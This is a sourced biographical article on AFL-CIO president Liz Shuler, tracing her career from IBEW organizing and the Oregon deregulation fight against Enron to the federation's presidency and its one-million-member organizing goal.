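# Liz Shuler: from IBEW organizer to first woman president of the AFL-CIO

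## Organizer and lobbyist for the electrical workers, 1993–2009

Liz Shuler is the president of the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO), the largest federation of labor unions in the United States, and the first woman to hold the post. She took office in August 2021, after her predecessor, Richard Trumka, died, and delegates re-elected her in June 2026. She was the federation's second-ranking officer for the twelve years before she became president. Before that she worked for the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), first at a branch in Portland, Oregon, then at its headquarters in Washington, D.C.

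### Locals, unions and the federation

An American union member usually belongs to a local, a branch that covers one employer, trade or area. Shuler belonged to IBEW Local 125, whose elected head, the business manager, was then Bill Miller. In *Testimony of William D. Miller, Jr*, Miller (2002) told a Senate committee that the local had about 3,700 members in five western states, nine in ten of whom worked for electric utilities. Locals do much of the bargaining with employers. In August 2011, for instance, Local 125's members at the utility Pacific Power voted down the company's contract offer and set a strike date, according to *Travis Eri elected to third term at IBEW Local 125* (2011) in the Northwest Labor Press.

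Locals belong to a national union, which charters them and employs lobbyists, researchers and trainers on their behalf. Many of these unions, including the IBEW, call themselves "international" because they also have members in Canada. A national union that joins the AFL-CIO is called an affiliate. The federation now has more than 60 affiliates with nearly 15 million members.

The AFL-CIO has little power over its affiliates. It does not negotiate their contracts, choose their officers or call their strikes. It can expel a union for corruption and rule on a dispute when two affiliates claim the same workers. Otherwise it lobbies, runs election campaigns, coordinates and persuades. An affiliate that dislikes the results can leave, as the Service Employees International Union and the Teamsters did in 2005. The service employees did not return for almost twenty years.

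Delegates from affiliated unions elect the AFL-CIO's officers at a convention, normally every four years. Larger unions send more delegates, and each union's vote is weighted by its size, according to Workday Magazine's 2009 article *Trumka announces candidacy for AFL-CIO presidency*. Ordinary members therefore never vote directly for the federation's leaders, and a candidate backed by the largest unions has most of the support she needs. The president heads the federation, and the secretary-treasurer ranks second and manages its finances. Between conventions, the federation is governed by an Executive Council made up of the officers and vice presidents, most of whom are presidents of affiliates. The council can fill a vacancy, as it did in 2021.

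The usual yardstick of labor's strength is union density, the percentage of employed wage and salary workers who are union members. Because density is a ratio, it can fall in a year when unions gain members, if employers add jobs faster than unions add people. Portland General Electric (PGE), the utility where Shuler's career began, gives a feel for the arithmetic. By Miller's figures, Local 125 represented 911 of its active employees in early 2002 and about 2,200 others had no union, so roughly 29 percent of the workforce had union representation. (Strictly, density counts members, and a union may represent some workers who never join.)

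### The clerical drive at Portland General Electric

Those 2,200 people without a union included the office staff. Shuler's father, Lance, was a PGE lineman and a member of Local 125, which had bargained with the company and its predecessors since 1900. Her mother, Joyce, worked as an estimator in the service and design department and had no union contract. Shuler worked in PGE's payroll office during college summers.

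In 1993 the company's clerical workers, most of them women, set out to organize. Shuler has described their motives in general terms, recalling in *History Maker*, a 2022 IBEW profile, that women at the company "were standing up and taking a risk" and that she wanted to be part of it. The profile also mentions unspecified concerns particular to women in the office. Much of the workers' motivation probably came from comparing themselves with the linemen, who had an enforceable contract with the same employer, while the clerical workers depended on its goodwill.

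Local 125 was an awkward fit for the campaign. Nearly all its members and staff were men, and Shuler thought they could not relate to everything that mattered to the clerical workers. So she, her mother and other colleagues visited the workers at home, where they could listen to complaints and explain collective bargaining with no supervisor nearby. PGE responded with captive-audience meetings, which are mandatory sessions where management argues against the union. Federal law allowed them at the time. The meetings let the company reach every voter at once during the workday, which the organizers could not do.

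The union lost the election. Shuler later said of the defeat, in the IBEW profile, that "you're always better off having taken that risk", because the people involved learn something. Her official biography, the Aspen Institute's *Liz Shuler*, includes the more practical lesson that a local must be able to mobilize people, especially women. Neither remark explains why a majority voted no. All of these accounts come from Shuler or from organizations friendly to her, and none includes PGE's side of the campaign.

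The accounts also disagree about how she came to work for the union. According to an IBEW article that tED magazine carried in 2021, Local 125 hired her as an organizer a few months after she graduated from the University of Oregon in 1992. According to the 2022 profile, she was doing part-time public relations and political consulting when her father suggested that she call Miller for advice. Miller took her to a meeting with lobbyists in Salem, the state capital, and she began political work for the local before telling him that she should be an organizer too. The University of Oregon's *Liz Shuler of AFL-CIO is A Voice for the People* describes her as a PGE clerical worker who joined the drive and went onto the union's staff after the drive failed.

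Shuler's own account in 2016 best fits the university's order of events. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Breaking the cement ceiling of trade unions*, she said that "we lost that election" and that she then "ended up going to work for the local union anyway". The 2022 profile is much more detailed and draws on several of her old colleagues, which favors the political start. Both accounts could be roughly right if her early work for Miller was informal or part-time, but that is a guess. The evidence is reasonably firm that she was working on the drive in 1993 and that she entered the labor movement through campaigns and staff work, without an apprenticeship in the electrical trade.

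At 23, Shuler was the only woman on the local's staff. She told the Monitor that she encountered sexual harassment and dismissive comments as well as encouragement. She ran trainings, built an early website for the local, wrote its sexual harassment policy and lobbied in Salem.

### Enron and the Oregon electricity market

The lobbying led to what IBEW accounts describe as her first big victory. Enron, a Houston energy trading company, wanted states to open their electricity markets to competition. In July 1996, it announced that it would buy PGE.

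PGE was then a regulated monopoly that generated or bought power, carried it over its own lines and sold it to homes and businesses at rates that state regulators reviewed. In December 1997, under Enron's ownership, it asked to break up this arrangement. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 99-033* (1999) describes the plan. PGE would auction off all its power plants and supply contracts, including its cheap hydroelectric dams, and keep only the wires. Its roughly 650,000 customers would buy electricity from competing suppliers at unregulated prices, or choose from a short menu of packages that those suppliers bid to provide. The suppliers would pay PGE a regulated fee for delivery.

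Supporters of the plan argued that competition would use resources more efficiently than regulation and would bring new products and prices. The IBEW feared that a sale of the plants would put the people who ran them under new owners, and that competing suppliers would have reason to cut labor costs. The IBEW Journal's *Enron Drove Utility Deregulation* (2002) quotes Enron's former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling as saying that utilities needed to "depopulate and get rid of people". The quotation comes from an opponent, but the union's concerns about ownership and labor costs did not depend on it.

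Shuler's task was to find allies. By her account, they included electricity cooperatives, consumer groups and the rest of the labor movement, which first had to learn what electricity deregulation was. Her official biography adds environmental activists. Consumer advocates feared that deregulation would make household bills volatile, and environmentalists feared that it would threaten the energy-efficiency programs regulators had made utilities run.

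Minutes from April 9, 1997 are the best contemporary record of her part in it. The House Committee on Power Deregulation Work Group (1997) was drafting a restructuring bill, and those at the meeting included PGE, Enron, state regulators, public utilities, industrial customers and "Liz Schuler" of the IBEW. Shuler presented a page of amendments. When a representative of the Fair and Clean Energy Coalition, an alliance of environmental and consumer groups, asked whether the bill would cause layoffs, Shuler spoke about the labor issues. Enron's representative then gave the company's position on her proposals. Two days later the House Committee on Power Deregulation Work Group was still arguing about who should control conservation money and how to define a utility's unrecoverable investments. So besides rallying opposition to a bill, Shuler was trying to change the wording of one that might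 pass.

These records help establish the order of events, which later accounts muddle. According to the 2022 profile, the legislature rejected deregulation before Enron bought PGE in 1997. An IBEW newspaper report from August 2009 places the fight "in the wake of the Enron scandal", which is several years too late, since the scandal came in 2001. Jaquiss, in *Oregon Woman Elected President of National AFL-CIO*, writes that Shuler fought Enron when it already owned the utility. The fight began before the purchase was complete and continued afterward. Enron announced the deal in July 1996, Shuler was negotiating over the bill in April 1997, the takeover closed that July, and PGE filed its break-up plan in December.

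The 1997 session produced no restructuring law, and in January 1999 the utility commission rejected PGE's plan, mainly because of the risks to customers. Suppliers might not compete for households, whose rates could become unstable or rise. Oregonians might lose the benefit of the dams and of low-cost federal power, and nobody could reverse the sale if it went badly. The commission offered an alternative in which PGE would keep the dams and only industrial and most commercial customers could buy on the open market.

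The Oregon Legislative Assembly settled on a similar plan that summer. *Senate Bill 1149* (1999) let commercial customers buy electricity directly from competing suppliers, while households kept a regulated rate. Utilities did not have to sell their plants, and a charge on bills would pay for conservation and renewable energy.

This was largely a victory over Enron, which had wanted competition for everyone and did not get it. But the unions' accounts leave out how much of a compromise it was. Portland General Electric, then still an Enron subsidiary, wrote in 2002 that it had helped pass the 1999 law and supported it. Others also deserve credit. Jason Eisdorfer, a lawyer for the Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer group, wrote in *Restructuring in Oregon* that his organization led the fight against retail competition for households. Shuler moved to Washington in 1998, before the commission's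 ruling and the decisive session. The record supports describing her as the IBEW's lobbyist in a broad coalition during the 1997 round. The claim in tED magazine that she organized the coalition may also be true, but it relies on her own union's account.

Enron still hurt PGE's workers through their retirement savings. Since 1978, PGE had matched employees' savings with its own stock to supplement their pension. When Enron's takeover closed in July 1997, all employees' PGE shares automatically became Enron shares. Miller told the Senate committee that nobody warned members how different stock in a volatile trading company was from stock in a stable local utility. As the union understood the plan's rules, workers could not sell the matching shares before age 50, and after that could sell only a quarter a year.

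Enron's shares fell from about $81 in January 2001 to $26 by October 19. Around that date, the company froze the retirement accounts for roughly a month while it changed administrators, so employees could see their balances but could not sell. By mid-November the price was below $10. Miller named a 57-year-old lineman who had lost more than $985,000 with a year left before his planned retirement, and seven other employees who had each lost between $132,000 and $472,000.

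His "best guess" for PGE was a total loss of more than $800 million across nearly 3,100 people. That averages more than $250,000 each, so the figure deserves some caution. The headcount roughly equals PGE's whole workforce, which suggests that he was counting the non-union office staff along with the linemen. Shuler's father was among those who lost savings. According to the 2022 IBEW profile, he and his coworkers lost "everything". That is too strong as a general statement, because Local 125's members also had a traditional pension, separate from the stock plan. Enron's collapse destroyed the savings they had built up on top of that pension.

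### California and Washington, 1998–2009

By then Shuler had been at IBEW headquarters for three years. She had come there by way of California, where voters were to decide in June 1998 on Proposition 226. The measure, which supporters called "paycheck protection", would have required unions to get each member's consent every year before spending any of that member's dues on politics. (The IBEW article in tED magazine describes such laws as requiring members to renew their membership itself, which would be harsher.) A member who did nothing would have stopped contributing to the union's political work, so unions would have had to collect new permissions every year just to maintain their political funding.

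Voters rejected the measure. Arlene Holt Baker, later the AFL-CIO's executive vice president, led the federation's campaign against it, though some biographical accounts credit Shuler. Shuler's official biography says only that Edwin Hill, then the IBEW's secretary-treasurer, temporarily assigned her to California, where she mobilized IBEW members "to help defeat" the measure.

The assignment still helped her career. Later in 1998 the IBEW's president, John J. Barry, hired her as an international representative, a staff post in the union's political and legislative department. She was 28 and expected to stay in Washington for a couple of years. Rick Diegel, who ran the department, had noticed her at a labor rally in Oregon and said he searched the whole country before choosing her.

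According to the IBEW (2009), she lobbied Congress for the department and did grassroots political work with members around the country. The department also raised voluntary donations for the union's political fund, which matter because federal law bars unions from giving dues money to federal candidates. The IBEW credits Diegel and Shuler with "soaring growth" in those donations but gives no figures.

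Hill, who had since become president, made her his executive assistant in 2004. The tED magazine article gives the year as 2005, but *Oregon AFL-CIO backs Trumka, Shuler* (Northwest Labor Press, 2009) gives June 2004, and the later IBEW profile also gives 2004. She was the first woman and the youngest person to hold the job. She oversaw the union's daily operations and, according to the AFL-CIO's *Elizabeth Shuler*, was in charge of 11 major departments. These included education, research, public relations, workplace safety and the political department where she had started. She also helped make policy and advised Hill on high-level decisions.

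In the IBEW's *The Hard Work Ahead*, an interview from January 2010, Shuler called her appointment "somewhat controversial" because she was a woman and only in her mid-thirties. Hill had given her authority over those departments without a vote of members or delegates. She first stood for federation-wide office in September 2009, when AFL-CIO delegates elected her secretary-treasurer on Trumka's ticket.

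## Secretary-treasurer of the AFL-CIO, 2009–2021

### The 2009 election

John Sweeney, the AFL-CIO's president since 1995, retired in 2009. Trumka had been secretary-treasurer for the same fourteen years and was the obvious successor. In early July he named Shuler as his running mate, to replace him as secretary-treasurer. Arlene Holt Baker joined them on the ticket, seeking another term as executive vice president.

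Trumka's stated reason had to do with age. Shuler was 39 and he was about to turn 60. Finamore quotes him in *Backstage at the AFL-CIO Convention* calling her election an opportunity "to make the idea of joining a union relevant" to people whose picture of unions dated from the 1960s. Trumka also wanted a leadership that looked different from the old one, and Moberg treats the two women on the ticket as a symbol of the change he hoped to bring in *Taking the Helm, Trumka Calls for 'New Kind of Labor Movement'*. Convention votes were probably a reason too. The IBEW was one of the larger affiliates and brought many of them, and no IBEW member had ever held one of the federation's top posts.

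For a few weeks Shuler had an opponent, Greg Junemann, president of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, who had entered the race in June on a platform of financial stability. Kelber's *IFPTE President Junemann Announces A Run for AFL-CIO Secretary-Treasurer* (2009) reports that he promised to streamline the AFL-CIO's operations and be open with affiliates about its finances. His union had grown by 250 percent in little more than a decade. Government Executive's *IFPTE President to Run for AFL-CIO Secretary-Treasurer* (2009) suggested that this growth, some of it among federal employees, might attract leaders who saw the public sector as labor's best prospect.

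The federal unions did not rally behind Junemann, however. Government Executive's *I'm Not Shocked, Or Anything* (2009) noted that the American Federation of Government Employees endorsed Trumka's whole ticket. In late July, Junemann withdrew and backed the ticket himself, according to the IBEW officers' column *From The Officers* (2009).

Delegates chose Shuler by acclamation, approving the only candidate without counting ballots, according to two reports from the convention, *New AFL-CIO chief Trumka pledges to lead labor in fight to rebuild* (Gruenberg, 2009) and *Two of top three posts go to women in AFL-CIO election* (People's World). Some biographical summaries incorrectly say that she defeated Junemann in Pittsburgh on September 16. She was unopposed again in 2017 (WGBH, *AFL-CIO President Richard Trumka Wins A Third 4-Year Term*, 2017).

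Shuler was the first woman elected secretary-treasurer at an AFL-CIO convention, as stated in her official biography, which the Shanker Institute's *Elizabeth "Liz" H. Shuler* reproduces. Many accounts wrongly call her the first woman to hold the post. Barbara Easterling of the Communications Workers of America held it for part of 1995, before Trumka won it at that year's convention. The IBEW column is similarly precise, calling Shuler only the second woman to run for the position. Another woman, Linda Chavez-Thompson, had already won a top office at a convention, becoming executive vice president in 1995.

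### The federation's finances

Besides managing the federation's money, Shuler oversaw six of its departments. She inherited weak finances. In mid-2008 the federation owed $90.6 million and had assets worth $88.3 million. It also had a multimillion-dollar budget deficit. Shuler had managed large parts of the IBEW's $100 million budget, but she told Workday Magazine in July 2009 that she had no set ideas yet for closing the deficit and wanted to bring the affiliates together to work out a plan.

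Much of the federation's income comes from its affiliates, which pay it a fixed amount per member. When affiliates lose members or leave, its income falls, and a secretary-treasurer can do little about that except cut costs or persuade unions to pay more. Shuler seems to have seen the job in those terms. She told the IBEW in January 2010 that the main question was "are our affiliates getting the most bang for their buck?"

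Her official biography credits her with "turning deficits into surpluses" and with steering the federation through several fiscal crises, including the COVID-19 pandemic. It gives no years or amounts, and without such figures readers have only the federation's word for the claim. The claim could easily be checked against the annual LM-2 reports that federal law requires the AFL-CIO to file with the Labor Department, which list its receipts, spending, assets and liabilities. Strong evidence would be receipts that exceeded spending in most years after 2009 and assets that came to exceed liabilities, but the biography's wording would also fit just a couple of good years.

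Press reports suggest that money was still short in 2017, eight years into her tenure. That year Trumka dismissed dozens of staff and dissolved departments. He said the restructuring would tighten the federation's focus on campaigns, while HuffPost's *AFL-CIO Employees Are Fighting Furloughs Inside Their Building* describes a 2017 reorganization "aimed at shoring up its budget". By the AFL-CIO's account, most employees accepted two weeks of unpaid furloughs. Members of one staff union, Local 2 of the Office and Professional Employees, voted the furloughs down, and early retirements and layoffs followed in their unit.

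The dispute with Local 2 worsened. In October 2018 the federation imposed its "last, best and final offer" on about 50 support staff, including janitors, cafeteria workers, accountants and secretaries. They had already voted unanimously to authorize a strike, and they picketed the headquarters during their lunch hour, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO support staffers walk informational picket line* (2018). American labor law lets an employer impose terms when bargaining reaches a deadlock, but unions usually condemn companies that do so. The press reports attribute the restructuring to Trumka and do not establish how much of it was Shuler's doing. As chief financial officer, she was very probably involved, and if the budget did return to surplus, staff cuts were part of the reason.

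The claim about the pandemic has some indirect support. Candid, an organization that publishes nonprofits' tax filings, has a 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* from a "federation of labor unions" that appears to be the AFL-CIO. The filer reported 431 employees on that return and 428 on its 2021 return, and its program revenue rose from $68.4 million to $69.9 million. If the filer is the AFL-CIO, the pandemic did not cause a collapse in its main income or another large round of layoffs. The figures do not show whether it ran a surplus.

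### Young workers

Trumka gave Shuler the job of reaching young workers, and she made it the theme of her first months in office. She told delegates in Pittsburgh that unions had to reach people under 35 who did not see them as an answer to their economic problems. She argued that young people knew little about unions rather than disliking them, and that this was the unions' fault. At the campaign launch, she had urged unions to use Facebook and Twitter and promised to encourage members to build a "virtual" union hall.

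A new survey of workers aged 18 to 34, which the AFL-CIO had commissioned with Working America, its organization for people without a union at work, gave her evidence of need. Levinson reports in *AFL-CIO* that 31 percent of respondents had no health insurance, up seven points from a similar survey in 1999, and that the share who felt optimistic about their economic future had fallen 22 points to 53 percent. Shuler (2009) wrote in *Young Workers* that young workers belonged to the first generation in recent history likely to end up worse off than their parents.

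The same survey complicated her diagnosis. Half of respondents said employees were better off with a union, and 23 percent said they were worse off. The pollster, Guy Molyneux, said young workers viewed unions more favorably than older workers did. In These Times' *Are Young Workers Ready for Unions and Vice Versa* therefore found "dubious assumptions" in the new leaders' approach. If young people already leaned toward unions, better publicity would not be enough, and unions would also have to adapt to less stable service jobs and let younger members lead.

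In January 2010 Shuler told the IBEW that outreach to young workers would have an internal part, to mentor young leaders within unions, and an external part, to teach people in their twenties what unions do. She brought in Amanda Pacheco, a former teacher from the IBEW's education department, to help coordinate it. The lasting result was the Next Up Young Workers Initiative, which tED magazine describes as a program to create more opportunities for leadership and activism among younger members.

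It is hard to say what Next Up achieved. Trumka had campaigned on recruiting "millions" of young workers, according to a report on Daily Kos, but that was a slogan without a deadline. Sources also disagree about the starting point. Finamore writes that workers under 34 made up a quarter of union membership in 2009, while Levinson writes that only a quarter of the AFL-CIO's members were under 47. Finamore's figure is the better baseline, because Levinson's would mean that three-quarters of members were in the last two decades or so of working life, which is implausible.

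Broadcast Union News' *Here Comes Trumka* (2009) noted that union membership rates, which the Labor Department publishes by age, were then lowest among workers aged 16 to 24 and highest among those aged 55 to 64. A later rise among young workers would be weak evidence that Next Up worked, because affiliates do most of the organizing and employers decide where the jobs are. Better measures would be how many people the program trained and how many of them went on to lead campaigns or hold union office, but the accounts that list Next Up among Shuler's achievements give neither number.

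### Missouri and the pension rescue

Two campaigns late in her tenure had clearer results. The first was a referendum in Missouri on a "right to work" law. In many states, a union and an employer can agree that every worker under their contract must pay toward the cost of bargaining, even those who decline to join the union. A right to work law forbids such agreements. Supporters say nobody should have to pay a private organization to keep a job. Unions object that they must by law represent everyone under the contract, so workers could get the benefits without paying, and the union would have less money to bargain with.

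Missouri's legislature passed such a law in 2017. Unions gathered enough signatures to suspend it and force a statewide vote, and in August 2018 voters rejected it by about two to one. A 2019 article on the website of Rutgers University's labor school says that Shuler played "a leading role" in mobilizing Missourians but does not describe what she did. Much of the credit must go to the people who collected signatures and knocked on doors.

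Her part in the pension campaign is better documented, though only by her own union. In a multiemployer pension plan, many companies pay into one fund under their union contracts, often in a trade such as construction or trucking, where workers change employers frequently. If some of the companies go bankrupt, the fund still owes pensions to their former workers but has fewer employers paying in. By the late 2010s, several plans were in danger of collapse. Most of the IBEW's own funds were in good condition, but the union feared that failures elsewhere would endanger healthy plans.

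According to the IBEW's 2022 profile, Shuler drew up the plan for an AFL-CIO task force on retirement security. The profile connects the issue to the savings her father lost at PGE. Shuler chose Kenneth Cooper, the IBEW's secretary-treasurer, to lead the task force's group on multiemployer plans. The profile credits Cooper's group with persuading the Senate to include a rescue of these plans in the American Rescue Plan Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2021. The rescue was worth $83 billion, according to tED magazine. Cooper praised Shuler for uniting the labor movement behind the effort.

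Both accounts come from the IBEW and praise two of its own people. They also leave out how much depended on the election results. Republicans had resisted a rescue for years, and the law passed with no Republican votes, less than two months after Democrats took control of the Senate. Shuler probably contributed by getting unions with different interests to agree on a proposal before that opportunity came. That was useful, since a divided labor movement might have missed the opportunity, but she did not write the provision or supply the votes.

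### A consensus builder

Her colleagues usually describe her in similar terms. Lonnie Stephenson, Hill's successor as IBEW president, called her a "consensus builder" who does not want to be the center of attention, and said that on pensions she sat down with every group and looked for something that would work for all. Trumka told reporters in 2016 that she listened to people and then made "a sharp decision". He connected this to her sex, calling women "by nature more collaborative".

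Shuler largely agreed with him in her interview with The Christian Science Monitor that year. She conceded that it sounded stereotypical, but said men tended to be more confrontational and women more naturally tried to bring people together. She said all her mentors had been men because the movement had so few women leaders, and that a woman had to work twice as hard to be on a par with her male counterparts. She advised outnumbered women to recruit other women until there were enough to matter, or to find men who would stand up for them.

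The generalization about women does not hold up well. By 2019 union officials most often contrasted Shuler with another woman, Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, who had called for a general strike to end that winter's government shutdown. The Rutgers article, written while union presidents were considering who might succeed Trumka, describes Shuler as a well-liked team player and an excellent administrator. Some officials it quotes anonymously doubted she was dynamic enough to inspire people to join unions and feared she would merely preside over further decline. Several thought she was too close to the building trades, which are among the more conservative unions.

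John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, offered a friendlier version of the criticism. "If anything, she's guilty of being too much of a team player," he said, adding that she had the capacity to do more. The job may explain some of this. Shuler ran on the president's ticket and managed the budget while he spoke for the federation, so she had little reason to disagree with him in public. Her twelve years in the post are good evidence that she could keep the affiliates' trust, but they gave her few chances to show whether she could win support for changes the affiliates did not already want.

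## Succession in 2021, election in 2022 and the membership goal

### The undeclared contest of 2019

Early in 2019 Trumka and Shuler began asking union presidents whether they would support her as his successor, according to two senior union leaders whom the Rutgers article quotes anonymously. Trumka was 69 and had more than two years left in his term. The two leaders thought he might step down within months, but only if Shuler had strong support on the Executive Council, which then had 55 members.

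Three union presidents indicated that they were not ready to back Shuler or anyone else: Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), Lee Saunders of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) and Marc Perrone of the United Food and Commercial Workers. Together, their unions had nearly half of the federation's members. Several officials said Trumka then dropped the idea of leaving early, while the AFL-CIO insisted that he had no plans to leave before the next convention.

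The three may have had little against Shuler herself. Weingarten said she was more interested in how to make the federation effective than in who should lead it. Larry Cohen, a former president of the Communications Workers, had the same complaint about the whole contest and thought leaders should be discussing the fall in unions' share of private-sector workers from 35 percent to 6 percent.

The other likely candidate was Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union since 2014. She performed well on television and argued openly for strikes. Her supporters thought labor needed someone who could excite people outside the movement. Cecil Roberts, president of the United Mine Workers, also credited her with helping to press Congress to rescue the miners' pension fund. The case for Shuler, who was known as a consensus builder, was that the federation already had enough internal problems.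 Two of the country's largest unions had left, and some insiders complained that Trumka had gutted the immigration and civil rights departments.

Ordinary members have no direct vote, so Nelson's popularity with them could help her only if it swayed their leaders. Some of those leaders had reasons to oppose her. Sean McGarvey, who headed the federation's building trades, said the Green New Deal, a climate program Nelson supported, would eliminate half of the AFL-CIO's jobs, which Nelson disputed. Her union had also fought the Machinists and the Transport Workers over who should organize flight attendants at particular airlines.

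### From acting president to elected president

Trumka died of a heart attack on August 5, 2021. That year's convention had been postponed to June 2022, so the federation needed a president for the ten months in between. Shuler, as the second-ranking officer, became acting president. The constitution lets the Executive Council fill vacancies in its own ranks without a meeting of delegates. The AFL-CIO (2017) identifies this provision as Article VI, Section 4 in a set of convention amendments.

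The council elected Shuler on August 20. People's World's *AFL-CIO Executive Council elects Shuler, Redmond to fed's top two jobs* gives the sequence of events, and Portside's *'It's a Huge Day'* adds that she had no opponent and that the AFT, AFSCME and the Machinists formally backed her. Two of those unions had declined to commit in 2019, and Weingarten seconded her nomination. The unions praised Shuler as someone who would build consensus and keep things as they were. Those qualities were more attractive after Trumka's sudden death than when he was healthy and the union presidents could wait to commit.

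The council also elected Fred Redmond, a vice president of the United Steelworkers, to succeed her as secretary-treasurer. He was the first Black person to hold that office and was to lead a task force on racial justice. The third officer was Executive Vice President Tefere Gebre, who had come to the United States as a refugee from Ethiopia. For the first time, the top leadership included no white men. The council had changed less. Women made up only about a quarter of it, although they were nearly half of all union members by then, up from a third in 1983, according to a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor.

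Reuters reported that people in the labor movement were discussing Nelson and Weingarten as possible challengers for 2022, but neither ran. On June 12, 2022, delegates in Philadelphia elected Shuler to a four-year term, again without opposition, and kept Redmond as secretary-treasurer.

In August 2021, the council voted to make Shuler the first woman to hold the presidency. In June 2022, she became the first woman convention delegates had elected to it. Many accounts merge these two events. Bloomberg Law's *Shuler Wins AFL-CIO Presidency, First Woman Elected to Role* (2022) uses the phrase "formally elected" for the second. She has never faced an opponent in a vote for federation-wide office, because Greg Junemann withdrew before the 2009 vote and nobody has run against her since.

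### Lobbying or organizing

When Shuler took over, the AFL-CIO was divided over how to spend its money. Under Trumka, it had concentrated on passing the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, a federal bill that would remove many of the legal obstacles to forming a union and winning a first contract. The House passed the bill in March 2021, but it stalled in the Senate. Some affiliates wanted the federation to move resources from lobbying to organizing, which would add members under existing law. The Service Employees International Union had left the federation in 2005 partly over the same question.

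Each side had a reasonable point. Employers can delay and defeat organizing drives under existing law, as the clerical workers at PGE had found, so spending on drives may add few members until the law changes. But a bill without enough votes in the Senate adds none, and a shrinking labor movement has less influence over who is elected to it.

Shuler declined to choose, saying after the council vote, "We can walk and chew gum at the same time." She called the PRO Act a "major focus" and also wanted Congress to pass the bipartisan infrastructure bill and attach labor standards to the Democrats' $3.5 trillion budget plan. But she said the most important thing was unity among the federation's affiliates, which then numbered 56. She did not say how much money would move, or from where.

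### One million in ten years

In Philadelphia, Shuler said the AFL-CIO would set up a Center for Transformational Organizing and that its unions would together organize at least one million workers in ten years.

The center was supposed to help unions organize together. Most organizing happens one union and one employer at a time, an old weakness because a single union may lack the researchers and staff to take on a large company or a whole industry. The AFL-CIO's *Senior Researcher* (2024), a job advertisement, says the center's purpose is to support large campaigns by several unions at once, especially in the South, where unions are weakest. In an interview in Michigan Public's *Organizing and adding members are top goals*, Shuler promised shared resources, "real metrics" and a goal for each union, so the unions could hold one another accountable every year. She thought earlier presidents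 had failed because the federation "ran out in front" and the unions did not follow.

The goal of a million more members drew immediate criticism. In *The AFL-CIO's Official New Goal*, Hamilton Nolan argued that the federation had in effect adopted a target of continued decline. He noted that union membership in the United States fell from 14.8 million in 2011, or 11.8 percent of workers, to 14.0 million in 2021, or 10.3 percent. A million more would bring it to 15 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes these figures, expected the economy to add 12 million jobs over the decade. Nolan put total employment in 2032 at 166 million, which would make 15 million members 9 percent of workers.

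The calculation is flawed because the 10.3 percent is a share of wage and salary workers, of whom there were about 136 million in 2021, while the projection of total employment also includes the self-employed. If the 12 million new jobs are added to the smaller base, there would be 148 million workers, and 15 million members would be 10.1 percent of them. The goal therefore implied that density would fall slightly, not to 9 percent. That is still a poor result for a plan that Shuler said would bring "unprecedented union growth". Nolan thought unions should aim to double their density, and he reckoned that even half of that increase, to around 15 percent, would take at least seven million new members.

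Steve Downs, a retired New York subway operator and union officer, reached the milder conclusion in Labor Notes' *Two Contrasting Visions of the Labor Movement Were on Display in June*, calling the goal a "plan to stagnate". He also asked what would happen to a union that missed its goal, and why the federation had not published the goals for each union, which members would need to hold their leaders to account. Downs also disputed Shuler's comparison of the center to the American Federation of Labor's "investment" in the industrial unions of the 1930s. The AFL's leaders opposed those unions and expelled them in 1937.

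Even Weingarten, an ally, said of the goal, "Is it too low? Of course it's too low!" but she told reporters that it mattered to have a number at all. Shuler told Nolan that a million was a target "we could get every union in the federation to buy into", and that any goal would be hollow without the unions' full support.

This accurately describes her limited powers, but if every union must agree, the least ambitious ones set the number. Nolan suggested that she name the unions that had refused a higher figure and let their members pressure them. Shuler was never likely to do that, since she would have lost the agreement she had just obtained, and perhaps some affiliates.

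### Did the unions reach the goal?

In June 2026 the AFL-CIO announced that it had met its membership goal nearly seven years early. "We got it done in three," Shuler told the convention in Minneapolis, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO's 30th Constitutional Convention kicked off in Minneapolis*. The IBEW repeated the claim, and The Stand (2026) gives the time as just over three years. All three sources are friendly to the federation and rely on its own count.

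Whether the claim is right depends on what the federation meant by a million. The figure could be the number of workers who join or form a union, or the net growth in total membership. The first number is normally larger because unions lose members every year when workplaces close, employers cut jobs, and people retire or quit.

In 2022 Shuler was ambiguous about whether the goal meant workers organized or net growth in membership. She promised to "organize" a million workers, but also to "grow our movement" by that many. When NPR's interviewer observed that a million new members on a base of 12.5 million would be growth of 8 or 9 percent, she replied, "Correct," which implied net growth. By 2026 the claim was about workers organized.

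| Measure | 2021 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Members of all U.S. unions (BLS) | 14.0 million | 14.7 million (2025) |
| Union density (BLS) | 10.3% | 10.0% (2025) |
| AFL-CIO affiliates | 56 | 65 (2026) |
| Workers the AFL-CIO says it represents | 12.5 million | nearly 15 million (2026) |

After a decade of losses, net membership rose by about 650,000 in four years, from 14.012 million in 2021 to 14.665 million in 2025 (Gruenberg, 2026, *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*). This growth is compatible with the federation's claim if unions organized a million people and lost several hundred thousand others, but it does not confirm the claim. A list of campaigns would confirm it if the list showed how many workers were in each and whether they had won a contract. The convention speech instead gave examples, including bus manufacturers in the Deep South, Trader Joe's stores and 27,000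 school employees in Fairfax, Virginia.

Union density fell because employment grew faster than membership. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) puts density at 10.0 percent, which implies about 147 million wage and salary workers. To keep the 2021 rate, unions would have needed about 15.1 million members, some 400,000 more than they had. Even if they had achieved a net gain of one million in four years rather than ten, density would still have fallen. Part of the job growth was recovery from the pandemic, which Shuler could not control, but the critics of 2022 were right that the goal was too small to reverse the decline.

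Shuler also told delegates that union membership was at its highest in 16 years. That is wrong if she meant the number of members, since Gruenberg's own figures show 14.82 million in 2017. The statistic appears to count all workers represented by unions, including nonmembers. *Union membership rose in 2025*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, reports that unions represented 16.5 million workers, the most in 16 years.

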